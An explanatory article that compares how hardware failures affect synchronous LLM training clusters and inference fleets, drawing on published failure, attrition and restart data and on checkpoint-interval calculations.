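# Why training clusters are more fragile than inference fleets when hardware fails and is not replaced

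## What do training clusters and inference fleets do differently?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running the model on a huge body of text in batches and correcting the weights slightly after each one. Inference, or serving, uses the weights to answer requests without changing them. Both run on accelerators (chips, for short), which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

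A training cluster is the set of chips that work together on one training run. An inference fleet is all the chips a developer uses to serve finished models. The same type of chip can do either job, but the jobs differ in how many chips must be working at the same time for any of them to do useful work. That number largely determines how much one broken chip disrupts the job.

Training a large model takes many chips because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the data traffic of training, gives figures for both limits. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes. Training it takes four to ten times as much memory, or 800 gigabytes to 2 terabytes, because the chips must also store intermediate results and the data used to update the weights. A high-end chip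 has tens of gigabytes, or hundreds in some cases. Even a model with 1.3 billion weights, small by current standards, would take more than three years to train on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using a single GPU.

### One training step

In the simplest training arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model. At each step, each chip receives its own share of the text, runs it forward through the model, and compares the predictions with the tokens that actually came next. It then works backward through the layers to find the gradient, which measures, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Because the chips have processed different text, their gradients differ. An operation called an all-reduce adds up the gradients from all the chips and gives every chip the same total. Each chip then applies the same correction to its own copy,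 so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

In its most basic form the correction is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(w_t)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_i$ for the gradient from chip $i$, $N$ for the number of chips and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the size of the correction. (Practical methods also keep running averages of past gradients, which make up most of the "optimizer state".) The sum runs over all $N$ chips, so nobody has the new weights until the last gradient is in. And the next gradients have to start from the new weights, so a fast chip cannot run ahead. This is synchronous training: every chip must finish each step before any can start the next.

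Avesani and colleagues give an example with GPT-2, an early model of about 128 million weights, on eight GPUs. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens per step and then joins an all-reduce over 256 megabytes of gradients. A common all-reduce method arranges the GPUs in a ring and passes the gradients around in chunks, with each GPU adding its own contribution before it passes the chunk on. Each GPU sends about 448 megabytes this way. Every chunk has to pass through every GPU, so the sum never completes if one is removed.

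### How developers split a model

The arrangement just described is data parallelism, in which every chip holds the same model but processes different data. The size of the model is therefore limited by the memory of a single chip. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, estimates that a Google TPU with 96 gigabytes of memory could train a model of at most about 9 billion weights this way. In a variant called fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the weights and optimizer state and fetches the other slices from its peers just before it needs them. This saves a lot of memory, but leaves no chip with a complete copy.

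Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several chips. Each chip does part of a large matrix multiplication, and the chips then combine their partial results, typically with two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the GPT-2 example, this means one all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass.

Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so eight chips could hold 12 each, with each chip passing its output to the next. To keep the later chips from idling, the software splits each batch into smaller pieces and feeds them through one after another.

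The layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many alternative subnetworks, or "experts". *Accelerating Compound LLM Training Workloads with Maestro* (2026) explains that the model sends each token to only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so tokens travel between chips to reach them.

Where developers use each parallelism method depends on how the accelerators are connected. A node is one server, usually with four or eight accelerators. A scale-up domain is a set of accelerators that share very fast links, with roughly ten times the bandwidth of the ordinary datacentre network (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, 2026). A node can be a whole domain, as in the cluster described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), where each node has eight Nvidia GPUs in a single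 domain. A domain can also span several nodes, as in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, where 18 four-GPU trays form a single domain of 72 GPUs (*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, 2026). Manufacturers plan domains of 1,152 accelerators. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside a domain, where the links can carry the constant traffic, and run pipeline and data parallelism between domains.

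Large runs combine several of these methods. A training replica is a group of chips that holds one full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs at Meta in which a single replica consists of thousands of GPUs and a normal step takes about 20 seconds. In a run like that, many other chips depend on each chip. Its tensor-parallel partners need its partial results within milliseconds, the next pipeline stage needs its output, and its counterparts in the other replicas need its gradients by the end of the step.

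The coupling slows training even when nothing is broken. Devraj and colleagues timed about 300,000 collective operations (such as all-reduces) while training four language models on identical Nvidia GPUs. GPUs with equal work still reached the same operation hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In a domain of eight, GPUs could spend nearly 40% of their tensor-parallel communication time waiting for the slowest. The slowest GPU changed from moment to moment, so a single defective unit does not explain the delay. A dead GPU causes the same kind of wait, which lasts until the software times out.

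Developers protect against this with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state from which a stopped run can resume. Meta's checkpoints contain the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the training data. Its system writes one to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour at 20 seconds a step. When a GPU or server fails in conventional synchronous training, all the chips restart from the last checkpoint. Some methods synchronize the chips less tightly, including the one in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), but synchronous training remains the usual practice.

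### One request

A serving replica is a group of chips that holds one full copy of a finished model and answers requests by itself. It typically has several to dozens of GPUs, according to *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, a paper from Nvidia (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026). The replica loads the weights into memory once, at startup, and takes some minutes to get its software ready, after which it may run for weeks.

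When a request comes in, a router picks one replica to handle it. The replica first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill. For each prompt token, it stores two sets of numbers per layer, called keys and values, in a KV cache and uses them when processing later tokens. In the next phase, decode, the replica produces the answer one token at a time, reading the entire cache and adding an entry for each new token. Once the answer is complete, the replica can discard the cache.

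The cache is temporary, but it is by no means small. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

$$2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$$

for $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads (parallel units in each layer that produce keys and values), $D$ numbers per head, $S$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take separate space. A model like Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights needs 320 kibibytes per token, or about 40 gibibytes for a single prompt of 128,000 tokens. Many newer systems keep parts of the cache for reuse, for instance when thousands of requests open with the same instructions. That saves work, but a replica that loses the cache can always rebuild it from the text.

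Serving replicas don't need to communicate with each other because their weights no longer change, so replicas that load the same file keep identical weights. The answer to a request depends on the weights and the text of that request, plus some randomness if the developer wants varied answers. Calculating it involves no equivalent of the sum over $N$ chips in the training formula.

If one inference replica fails, the router sends its traffic to the others. Requests in progress start over on another replica, and Saereesitthipitak and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the lost cache typically takes seconds. The operator mainly loses capacity. If the remaining replicas were already busy, users wait longer, and under sustained load some requests may fail.

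The chips inside a serving replica depend on each other much as they do in training, because the replica uses the same methods to split the model. One failed chip can stop the whole replica, and some replicas are very large. *Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads in Large-Scale Language Model Serving* (2026) cites a configuration of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 that spreads decoding over 320 GPUs. Even so, a chip failure in serving affects only one replica, whereas in a synchronous training run it can stop the whole cluster.

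### Two meanings of "fragile"

People who call training clusters fragile usually mean that one chip failure or software crash stops the whole job until somebody or something restarts it. Any event that stops a job this way is an interruption, whether or not it damages the hardware. "Fragile" could also mean that the cluster eventually loses the ability to do the job at all. Some chip failures are permanent, meaning that only repair or replacement can fix them, and without replacements the number of working chips falls until too few remain for the job. The attrition rate, which is the share of working chips lost to permanent failure in a year, measures how fast this decline happens.

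A stall does not mean that a training cluster is permanently lost. Operators can remove the dead node and restart on the remaining chips, if the job still fits on them. A cluster that stops several times a day might lose very few chips in a year. In Nvidia's own records, most restarts of serving replicas showed no sign of a serious hardware fault. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues counted 5,762 such restarts over 18 weeks in a cluster of 918 GPUs, and in 4,443 of them the replica came back on the same GPUs with no sign of such a fault. The other restarts were ambiguous, so the share of harmless ones may be higher.

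Stalls are well measured because they cost money by the minute and operators log them. Salpekar and colleagues, for example, sort the interruptions to a run on about 32,000 GPUs by the component responsible, from memory faults to software bugs. Engineers also track goodput, the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful work.

Attrition is harder to measure. Large AI datacentres have existed for only a few years, and their owners often upgrade chips well before they break. People therefore infer how long AI chips physically last, often from older supercomputers, and their estimates vary widely. None of the estimates below is a measured attrition rate for a modern AI fleet. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a loss rate of 0.3 per year from the record of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. At that rate, only about 41% of chips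 would survive three years. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke finds that more than 95% of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled positions lasted that long. Cooling may explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it. *a tai which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the lifetime of a GPU at five to seven years.

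Most developers can buy new chips, so for them this uncertainty is a budgeting problem. It is much more serious for an isolated project, an AI developer that has working chips but can get no new chips or spare parts. Sanctions, war or a need for secrecy might put a developer in that position. The project still has staff, software and electricity, but it has no chip plant. This is very different from the "self-sufficient AI" that the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, in which AI systems run their own mines, factories and chip plants without human labour. An isolated project also has little reason to retire a chip merely because it is out of date, so the lifespan that matters is the physical one.

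Such a project could plausibly lose the ability to train new models long before it lost the use of its existing ones. One serving replica of several to dozens of GPUs is enough to keep a model in use, while a frontier training run occupies tens of thousands at once. Yet a shrunken cluster can still train, only more slowly or on a smaller model, and a project with no alternative may be willing to wait. The time between the two losses depends on how fast the chips fail and how few of them each job needs.

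## How often does AI hardware fail, and how often for good?

The best-known count of interruptions comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights, which the company described in 2024. The run used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs and suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to the figures that Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) quotes. That is nearly eight a day. Clusters differ in size and studies differ in length, so the easiest way to compare them is to convert each count into events per chip per year:

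$$\frac{419}{16{,}384}\times\frac{365}{54}\approx 0.17$$

The result is 17 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. It is not the share of chips that break.

Several other records allow the same calculation. Salpekar and colleagues describe a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covers two Meta research clusters with 24,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, kept records on 504 B200s, the generation after the H100, while training a model called Solar Open with its partners.

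| Cluster | Chips | Period | Events | Events per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 run | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 interruptions | 17 |
| Meta, later job (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | about 74 days (implied by the rate) | 678 interruptions, or 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 10 |
| Meta, larger research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 16,000 | 11 months | 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days | 30 |
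| Meta, smaller research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 8,000 | 11 months | 2.34 failures per 1,000 node-days | 11 |
| Solar Open cluster (Lablup) | 504 | 55 days | 17 failures | 22 |

The last column is my arithmetic's weak point only for the later Meta job, where it assumes eight GPUs per server.

 The research clusters had eight per server too, and Salpekar and colleagues do not give a number.

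Failure rates vary widely even within one company. The larger research cluster swung between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days in under a year. During that time, a driver bug appeared and later went away, a handful of network links went bad, and engineers added health checks that exposed faults that had probably been there all along. Salpekar and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes. That is about 29 failures per 100 GPUs per year, nearly three times the rate of their 32,000-GPU job.

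The causes have also shifted. Hardware-related failures accounted for 78% of the interruptions to the 32,000-GPU job. GPU memory was the most common cause, with 155 interruptions. Devices on the PCIe bus, which connects GPUs, drives and network cards to the rest of the server, caused 122. Another 61 were communication timeouts, and 50 came from faulty GPU compute, which had once been the top cause.

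### From interruptions to dead chips

Meta attributed 148 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. Together these come to about 9 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year, and faulty GPUs alone to about 6. The combined rate matches the common claim that 9% of AI GPUs fail each year, but both rates count interruptions rather than failed GPUs. They include GPUs that crashed, passed a test after a reset and went back to work, and they count a GPU that crashed three times as three interruptions.

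The same calculation for the 32,000-GPU job gives about 3 per 100 chips per year for compute and memory together, and less than 1 for compute alone. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in compute faults to fixes for specific failure modes and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". The isolation makes the drop hard to interpret, because if Meta pulls a suspect GPU before it crashes the job, that lowers the interruption count but not the number of broken GPUs. Some of the PCIe interruptions also involved faulty GPUs.

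Many GPU errors can be cleared without new parts. Of the 17 failures on the Solar Open cluster, ten came with an error code from Nvidia's driver. Five of these concerned NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a node, and one concerned a control processor on the GPU. Nvidia prescribes a GPU reset for those six. Two GPUs had dropped off the bus, which requires rebooting the node, and two memory errors required only restarting the program. None of the ten codes calls for replacement as the first step. Some of those GPUs may still have been damaged, since a reset can clear an error without fixing its cause.

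Nodes with recurring problems inflate the counts further. Over 73 days and 224 training sessions, three of the Solar Open cluster's 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a node out of a job. Operators repeatedly excluded at least two of the three because they had become slow, and Lablup warns that exclusions mix confirmed hardware faults with degraded performance and precaution. Kokolis and colleagues searched systematically for such nodes and found 40 "lemons" in Meta's research clusters, between 1% and 2% of the total. GPUs were the root cause in only 28% of these cases, server memory in 21% and PCIe faults in 15%. In Meta's later job, seven servers caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption.

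### Memory that repairs itself, up to a point

Memory faults now top Meta's list, and GPUs can partly repair them. A GPU's memory carries extra bits that let it correct a single flipped bit automatically. It can detect two flipped bits in the same place but can't correct them, and they usually crash the program that was using the data. Nvidia's GPUs since the A100 generation can respond by row remapping. According to Nvidia's *Row Remapping*, every memory bank has spare rows, and the hardware replaces a degraded row with a spare the next time the GPU resets.

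Each GPU has a limited number of spare memory rows. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied remapping on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. The A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors in 895 days, and remapping succeeded every time. The H100s had 24 in 146 days, and remapping succeeded in 16 cases and failed in eight. Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of spare rows. An H100 in Delta has 2.4 times as much memory as an A100 but the same maximum of 512 remappings.

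A GPU can stay in service even when remapping fails, because the driver can stop using the faulty region of memory and end only the affected program. Counting both mechanisms, Cui and colleagues estimate that the H100s kept working after 92% of uncorrectable memory errors. Spare rows can't be added to a chip, though, so an isolated project's supply shrinks each time a reset puts one into use.

Uncorrectable memory errors are also rare per chip, even where they are numerous in total. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,693 GPUs in Delta and two other American supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter. Fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs in each machine had any uncorrectable memory error during the 259 to 388 days of records. Even if all of those GPUs had needed replacement, each machine would have lost less than 1% of its chips a year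 to memory errors. Yet the rate of such errors in Polaris was more than 2,500 times that in Delta, mostly because errors come in bursts. Polaris logged 39,144 on a single day. An error rate from one cluster is therefore a poor guide to another, and Delta, which has the best replacement data, was the most reliable of the three.

### Counts of replaced hardware

Delta's operators replaced four A100s in 895 days, all because they would not boot, and two H100s in 146 days, because of uncorrectable memory errors and failed remappings. Dividing by the total running time gives attrition rates of

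$$\frac{4}{448}\times\frac{365}{895}\approx 0.4\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2}{608}\times\frac{365}{146}\approx 0.8\%$$

a year. Over the same periods the logs recorded 14,821 critical errors on the A100s and 1,821 on the H100s. So there were thousands of errors for every A100 replaced, and about 900 for every H100. Many of the errors were illegal memory accesses, which buggy user code can cause on a perfectly healthy GPU.

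These are the most direct measurements of attrition available for modern AI chips, but they are based on only six GPU losses. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100 and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100 (95% Poisson intervals). Delta also puts little stress on its GPUs, which are liquid-cooled, average about 40°C and are idle roughly half the time, whereas a frontier training run keeps its chips busy around the clock.

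Meta evidently has better data. Kokolis and colleagues mention that it swapped GPUs in its larger research cluster at about three times the rate of the smaller one, and suggest that the larger cluster's workloads may have put more stress on them. The ratio is close to the 2.8-fold gap in failure rates, so interruptions and permanent failures may rise together. But the paper does not give the swap rate itself, so nobody outside Meta can calculate how many interruptions occur for each GPU that fails permanently.

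IBM's figures suggest higher losses. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of the eight-GPU servers in a cluster called Vela crashed in an average month over two years, and 5% in the worst month. These often-cited rates apply to whole servers, not individual GPUs. A main cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs. Less often, the links or switches between the GPUs failed. In both cases IBM had to take the server out of the cluster, and the vendor usually had to repair or replace it.

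At 2% a month, about 24% of servers crash in a year. The share of GPUs lost depends on how much of each broken server can be salvaged. If each crash destroys one of a server's eight GPUs, the attrition rate is 3% a year. If the other seven also become unusable because the board is dead and there is no spare, the rate is 24%. IBM never faced this problem because its vendor could supply parts, and it kept about 10% of its nodes in reserve, replenished with repaired or new machines. An isolated project would have to take parts from some broken servers to repair others. This would probably save most of the working GPUs, provided its technicians could move them between boards and test them. Even one lost GPU per crash may be an overestimate, since some crashes came from failed server memory, which IBM's own staff could replace quickly.

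### Do GPUs last only one to three years?

A much more pessimistic estimate, in circulation since 2024, is that a datacentre GPU under heavy AI load lasts one or two years, or three at most. It comes from an unnamed Google architect quoted in an investors' newsletter, with no supporting data. It may describe how long some operator keeps its GPUs, or experience with one bad batch, but it does not fit the records as a general claim about physical lifetimes.

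Delta's A100s had accumulated about 1,100 GPU-years by March 2025. If GPUs failed at a constant rate and lasted three years on average, about 370 would have failed in that time, but Delta's operators replaced only four. Lighter use could explain part of that gap, but not a factor of ninety. The Titan supercomputer's operators kept its GPUs running for nearly seven years, though they replaced many along the way. Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use. So old chips can survive that long, but we can't tell from his remark what share of the original ones did.

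Goedecke also thinks the three-year limit is too low, but he allows that newer GPUs may be less reliable because they draw more power, and that language models may strain them more than earlier workloads did. He distinguishes a GPU's physical life from its economic life. According to figures he cites, a B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work, so a company short of electricity can get two and a half times the output by replacing A100s that still work. Summit, a more efficient supercomputer, replaced Titan. When a company retires its GPUs after three or four years, the timing reflects the price of power and the pace of chip design more than when the GPUs would have failed.

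### Early failures, wear-out and shared defects

Engineers usually expect chip failures to follow a "bathtub" curve. Failures are frequent at first, as manufacturing and installation faults come to light, then settle at a low, fairly steady rate, and climb again as parts wear out. A single annual rate does not reflect this variation with age.

Delta went through the first two phases. During testing, the A100 system logged a critical error about every nine minutes. After repairs, replacements and software fixes, the interval rose to 1.4 hours, and the error rate showed no clear trend over the next two and a half years. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same machine, found that most uncorrectable memory errors had occurred during testing, on six of 848 GPUs, which the operators had probably replaced afterwards.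 The attrition rates of 0.4% and 0.8% leave out these early losses, so they suit a project whose chips are already in service when its supply ends. A project with newly delivered chips will probably lose some in the first months.

Nobody has published data on a wear-out phase for modern AI chips, so the best evidence of what can happen late in a machine's life comes from the Titan supercomputer. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU lifetimes from Titan's 18,688 GPU positions in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. The machine had three rounds of repairs, two to the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one to their circuit boards.

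The last round followed an unexpected failure. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which operated Titan, explains in a summary of the study that GPUs began to fail in 2016 because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their boards. The processor itself was not at fault, but once the resistor failed, the GPU was useless until someone replaced it. GPUs failed more often in positions far from the cool air and in those that the job scheduler used most. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found no strong link between memory errors and temperature, power or use in their A100 machines. The two findings are compatible because corrosion and flipped bits are different processes, but they mean that running the hardware cooler would not protect a project against every kind of failure.

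The GATE model's loss rate of 0.3 a year fits the years of Titan's resistor problem better than Titan's life as a whole. Over 100,000 GPU-years, that rate would mean about 30,000 failures, or more than one and a half for every GPU position in the machine.

For an isolated project, the more worrying feature of Titan is that its boards shared the defect. A project can plan for independent failures, because they remove chips at a predictable pace. A weak component on every board can go unnoticed for three or four years and then disable a large part of the fleet within months. Oak Ridge was able to have the boards reworked, but a project with no spare parts would need to make or salvage thousands of resistors. Such a repair might be feasible for a part this simple, but not for a flaw inside the chip. A fleet with several types of chip would be less exposed to a shared defect, though harder to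 use for a single training run.

Machines that nobody repairs do not necessarily fail faster. In spring 2018 Microsoft's Project Natick lowered a sealed datacentre to the seafloor off Orkney, in Scotland, for two years. Eight of its 864 servers failed, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. That is about 0.5% a year. Microsoft said this was one-eighth of the failure rate in a control group on land, which implies a rate of nearly 4% a year for the land servers. The container held nitrogen rather than air, and the sea kept it cool. Microsoft says the team suspected before the test that oxygen, humidity, temperature swings and repair staff jostling the equipment all contribute to failures on land.

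The Natick servers were not modern AI machines, which run much hotter, and eight failures are too few for a precise rate. Still, the trial suggests that a project could lose machines more slowly by controlling air and temperature and leaving healthy machines alone. The trial changed several conditions at once, so it cannot show which mattered most.

### A plausible range

A reasonable low estimate of the attrition rate for a fleet of modern GPUs past its early failures is 0.5% a year. This is based on Delta, which lost six GPUs across its A100s and H100s in about 1,340 GPU-years. The estimate assumes good cooling, moderate use and working parts around each chip.

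A middle estimate is 3% a year. IBM's server crashes give this figure if each crash means the loss of one GPU, and so do the compute and memory interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job if each interruption means a permanent chip failure. The two results agree partly by luck. Both count some faults that a reset or minor repair would fix, and both miss other losses, such as GPUs that Meta removed before they caused an interruption. The estimate is probably too high for permanent chip failures alone, but it is more reasonable for an isolated project, which will also lose the use of healthy chips when boards, power supplies and network parts fail.

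A high estimate of permanent failures is 10% a year, slightly above what the Llama 3 run would imply if every GPU and memory interruption had been permanent. Some of those interruptions were surely temporary, but a similar rate would result if each of IBM's server crashes permanently disabled three of the server's eight GPUs, which could happen in a project short of boards and skilled technicians. Continuous heavy use and the start of wear-out could also raise the rate.

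Rates of 24% or 30% are possible for a project that cannot salvage anything from a broken server, or during an episode like Titan's. They are better treated as separate disasters than as a steady yearly loss. The evidence for the whole range is thin because the only direct count of replacements covers six GPUs at one university, and the companies that run the largest fleets have not published their counts.

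## Why does one failed chip stop a synchronous training run?

If one GPU fails halfway through a step in a 16,384-GPU run, the others keep calculating until they need data from the failed one, which happens at the all-reduce at the latest. Then they wait. In NCCL, Nvidia's widely used library for communication between GPUs, a waiting GPU repeatedly checks a memory location for a signal that the data has arrived, so it can look busy long after training has stopped.

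The healthy GPUs cannot simply continue without the failed one. Salpekar and colleagues explain that communication libraries usually fix the list of participants when a job starts and cannot drop one later. In a sharded run, the failed GPU may also have held the only copy of part of the model. And a failure in the middle of an all-reduce can leave some GPUs with the new gradient total and others without it, so their copies of the model would no longer match if they continued. Restarting every GPU from the same checkpoint solves these problems, but it stops the whole cluster.

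### From failure to restart

The wait ends with a timeout. PyTorch, a common training framework, reports an error when an all-reduce has not finished within several minutes. Kokolis and colleagues point out that the GPU reporting the error may be working properly. The cause could be a dead GPU, a bad cable, a bug in the training code, or a GPU that is still loading data and never joined the operation. Health checks catch some faults sooner. Meta's research clusters check every node every five minutes, and if a check finds a serious problem, such as an unreachable GPU, the scheduler immediately removes the node and restarts its jobs.

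Next, operators or software must find the faulty machine among thousands. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that stopping, diagnosing and resuming a job can take several hours or even days. Operators can't replace every suspect machine instead, because a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs doesn't have enough spares. Meta has automated much of the search with software that collects traces from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. It identifies the operation the job is stuck on, then the GPU that failed to join or finish it. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs of hundreds of GPUs, the software picked the right server 97.8% of the time and included it in a short list of candidates in the remaining cases.

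The job then needs a replacement. Returning all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requesting a new set takes up to five minutes. Swapping in a GPU kept on standby is much faster. Large training jobs also start only when all their nodes are available. Lablup's scheduler needed 60 nodes to start the Solar Open run, and the cluster had only three more. After one hardware replacement, nobody had renewed the software licences for the new GPUs, so the system could not assemble 60 nodes and its automatic retries failed for hours.

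Once the machines are in place, the GPUs have to reconnect, which takes longer in larger clusters. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that ByteDance initially needed 1,047 seconds to set up communication on 2,048 GPUs. Much of that time went on barriers, points at which every process waits for all the others, and the number of barriers grew with the square of the cluster's size. A better design cut the setup to under 5 seconds, and to under 30 seconds on more than 10,000 GPUs. At Meta, which uses its own version of NCCL, setup time still rose from 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds at 98,000, a twelvefold increase for six times as many GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's version started jobs up to 11 times faster than standard NCCL at 96,000 GPUs.

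Every GPU then loads its part of the last checkpoint. On the 504-GPU Solar Open cluster, loading the checkpoint and the training data took a median of 31 minutes. Meta's entire restart took less time on a cluster 200 times the size, so good engineering can matter more than scale. The first training step after a restart is also slow. At Meta it can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and refill its queue of training data.

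Finally, the cluster repeats the steps it had completed since the checkpoint. Lablup examined 23 runs that ended abnormally and found that each had lost an average of 0.98 hours of work. Training took a median of 1.9 hours to resume when an automatic retry worked and 3.3 hours when people had to restart the job. Of 12 series of automatic retries, only four restarted training, and one series failed 30 times in a row because the underlying problem was still there.

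### Dividing one chip's reliability by thousands

How often a job goes through all this depends mainly on its size. Suppose each chip causes an interruption at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, independently of the others. Then $N$ chips cause $N\lambda$ interruptions per hour, and the job's mean time to failure is

$$T_{\text{job}} = \frac{1}{N\lambda} = \frac{T_{\text{chip}}}{N}$$

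where $T_{\text{chip}}$ is the mean time to failure of one chip. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, an analysis by a research group that studies trends in AI, takes $T_{\text{chip}}$ from the Llama 3 run. The 17 interruptions per 100 chips per year calculated earlier amount to one per roughly 50,000 GPU-hours.

Dividing 50,000 hours by the run's 16,384 GPUs gives about three hours between interruptions. The interval would be 30 minutes with 100,000 chips and three minutes with a million. A single chip has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of interrupting the job on a given day. With 16,384 chips, the chance of a day without an interruption is about 1 in 2,600.

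Kokolis and colleagues checked the division against Meta's job records and found that it fitted well for jobs from 32 GPUs up to about 4,000, the largest they had. Extending the trend, they project 1.8 hours between failures at 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes at 131,072. These times are shorter than Epoch AI's because the research cluster they studied failed more often per GPU than the Llama 3 cluster did.

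A few bad nodes cause a disproportionate number of failures, so real failures are not fully independent. One job on 1,024 GPUs in Meta's research clusters restarted 35 times after a node failure, and its restarts preempted other jobs 548 times. Operators can therefore raise the mean time to failure considerably by removing the worst nodes, but an isolated project that does this loses chips that still work most of the time.

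### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving more often reduces the work that a failure destroys, but each save takes time away from training. Epoch AI's analysis finds the best compromise with a short calculation. Let $c$ be the time that training pauses for each save, $t$ the time between saves, $g$ the number of GPUs and $\lambda$ the failure rate per GPU. Saving takes up a fraction $c/t$ of the time. Failures arrive at a rate of $g\lambda$, and since a failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, it destroys $t/2$ of work on average. The fraction of time lost is

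$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{g\lambda t}{2}$$

The first term falls as $t$ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum:

$$-\frac{c}{t^2} + \frac{g\lambda}{2} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{g\lambda}}$$

At this interval, the two terms are equal and the total loss is $\sqrt{2cg\lambda}$. A cluster with four times as many chips should save twice as often and loses twice the share of its time. Engineers have used this result since the 1970s. It assumes that failures are rare compared with saves.

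For Llama 3, Epoch AI assumes that a checkpoint stores three numbers for each of the 405 billion weights, at four bytes per number. That comes to 4,860 gigabytes, which Meta's storage could write in 2.43 seconds at its full speed of 2 terabytes per second. With a failure every three hours, the best interval is

$$t = \sqrt{2 \times 2.43\ \text{s} \times 11{,}000\ \text{s}} \approx 231\ \text{s}$$

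or about four minutes, and the loss is 2.1%.

The result depends heavily on how long each save takes. Kokolis and colleagues use five minutes for their clusters, which at the Llama 3 failure rate would mean saving every 43 minutes and losing 23% of the time. Lablup's saves took 18 to 32 seconds and its runs ended abnormally every 56 hours on average, so the best interval during the main phase of training was about 45 minutes. The team actually saved every 2.2 hours, which raised the calculated loss from about 1.3% to 2.2%, so a poorly chosen interval evidently does limited harm on a cluster of that size. In a later phase the team saved every 81.5 minutes and came within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum loss.

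### The cost of restarting

Epoch AI concludes from this type of calculation that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. If each save takes 2.5 seconds and one failure occurs per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster would need about 70 million GPUs before failures came as fast as it could save. Copying each GPU's state into the memory of four others would take only 0.32 seconds and raise that limit to about 560 million GPUs. The limit rises into the billions or far beyond when Epoch AI accounts for larger clusters training larger models.

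Salpekar and colleagues reach a much gloomier conclusion at about 100,000 GPUs. They put the interval between failures at 18 minutes and the restart at up to 10, which leaves 8 minutes for training:

$$\frac{18-10}{18} \approx 44\%$$

They call this unacceptable. Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, by contrast, achieved 95% to 97% effective training time with the same basic method.

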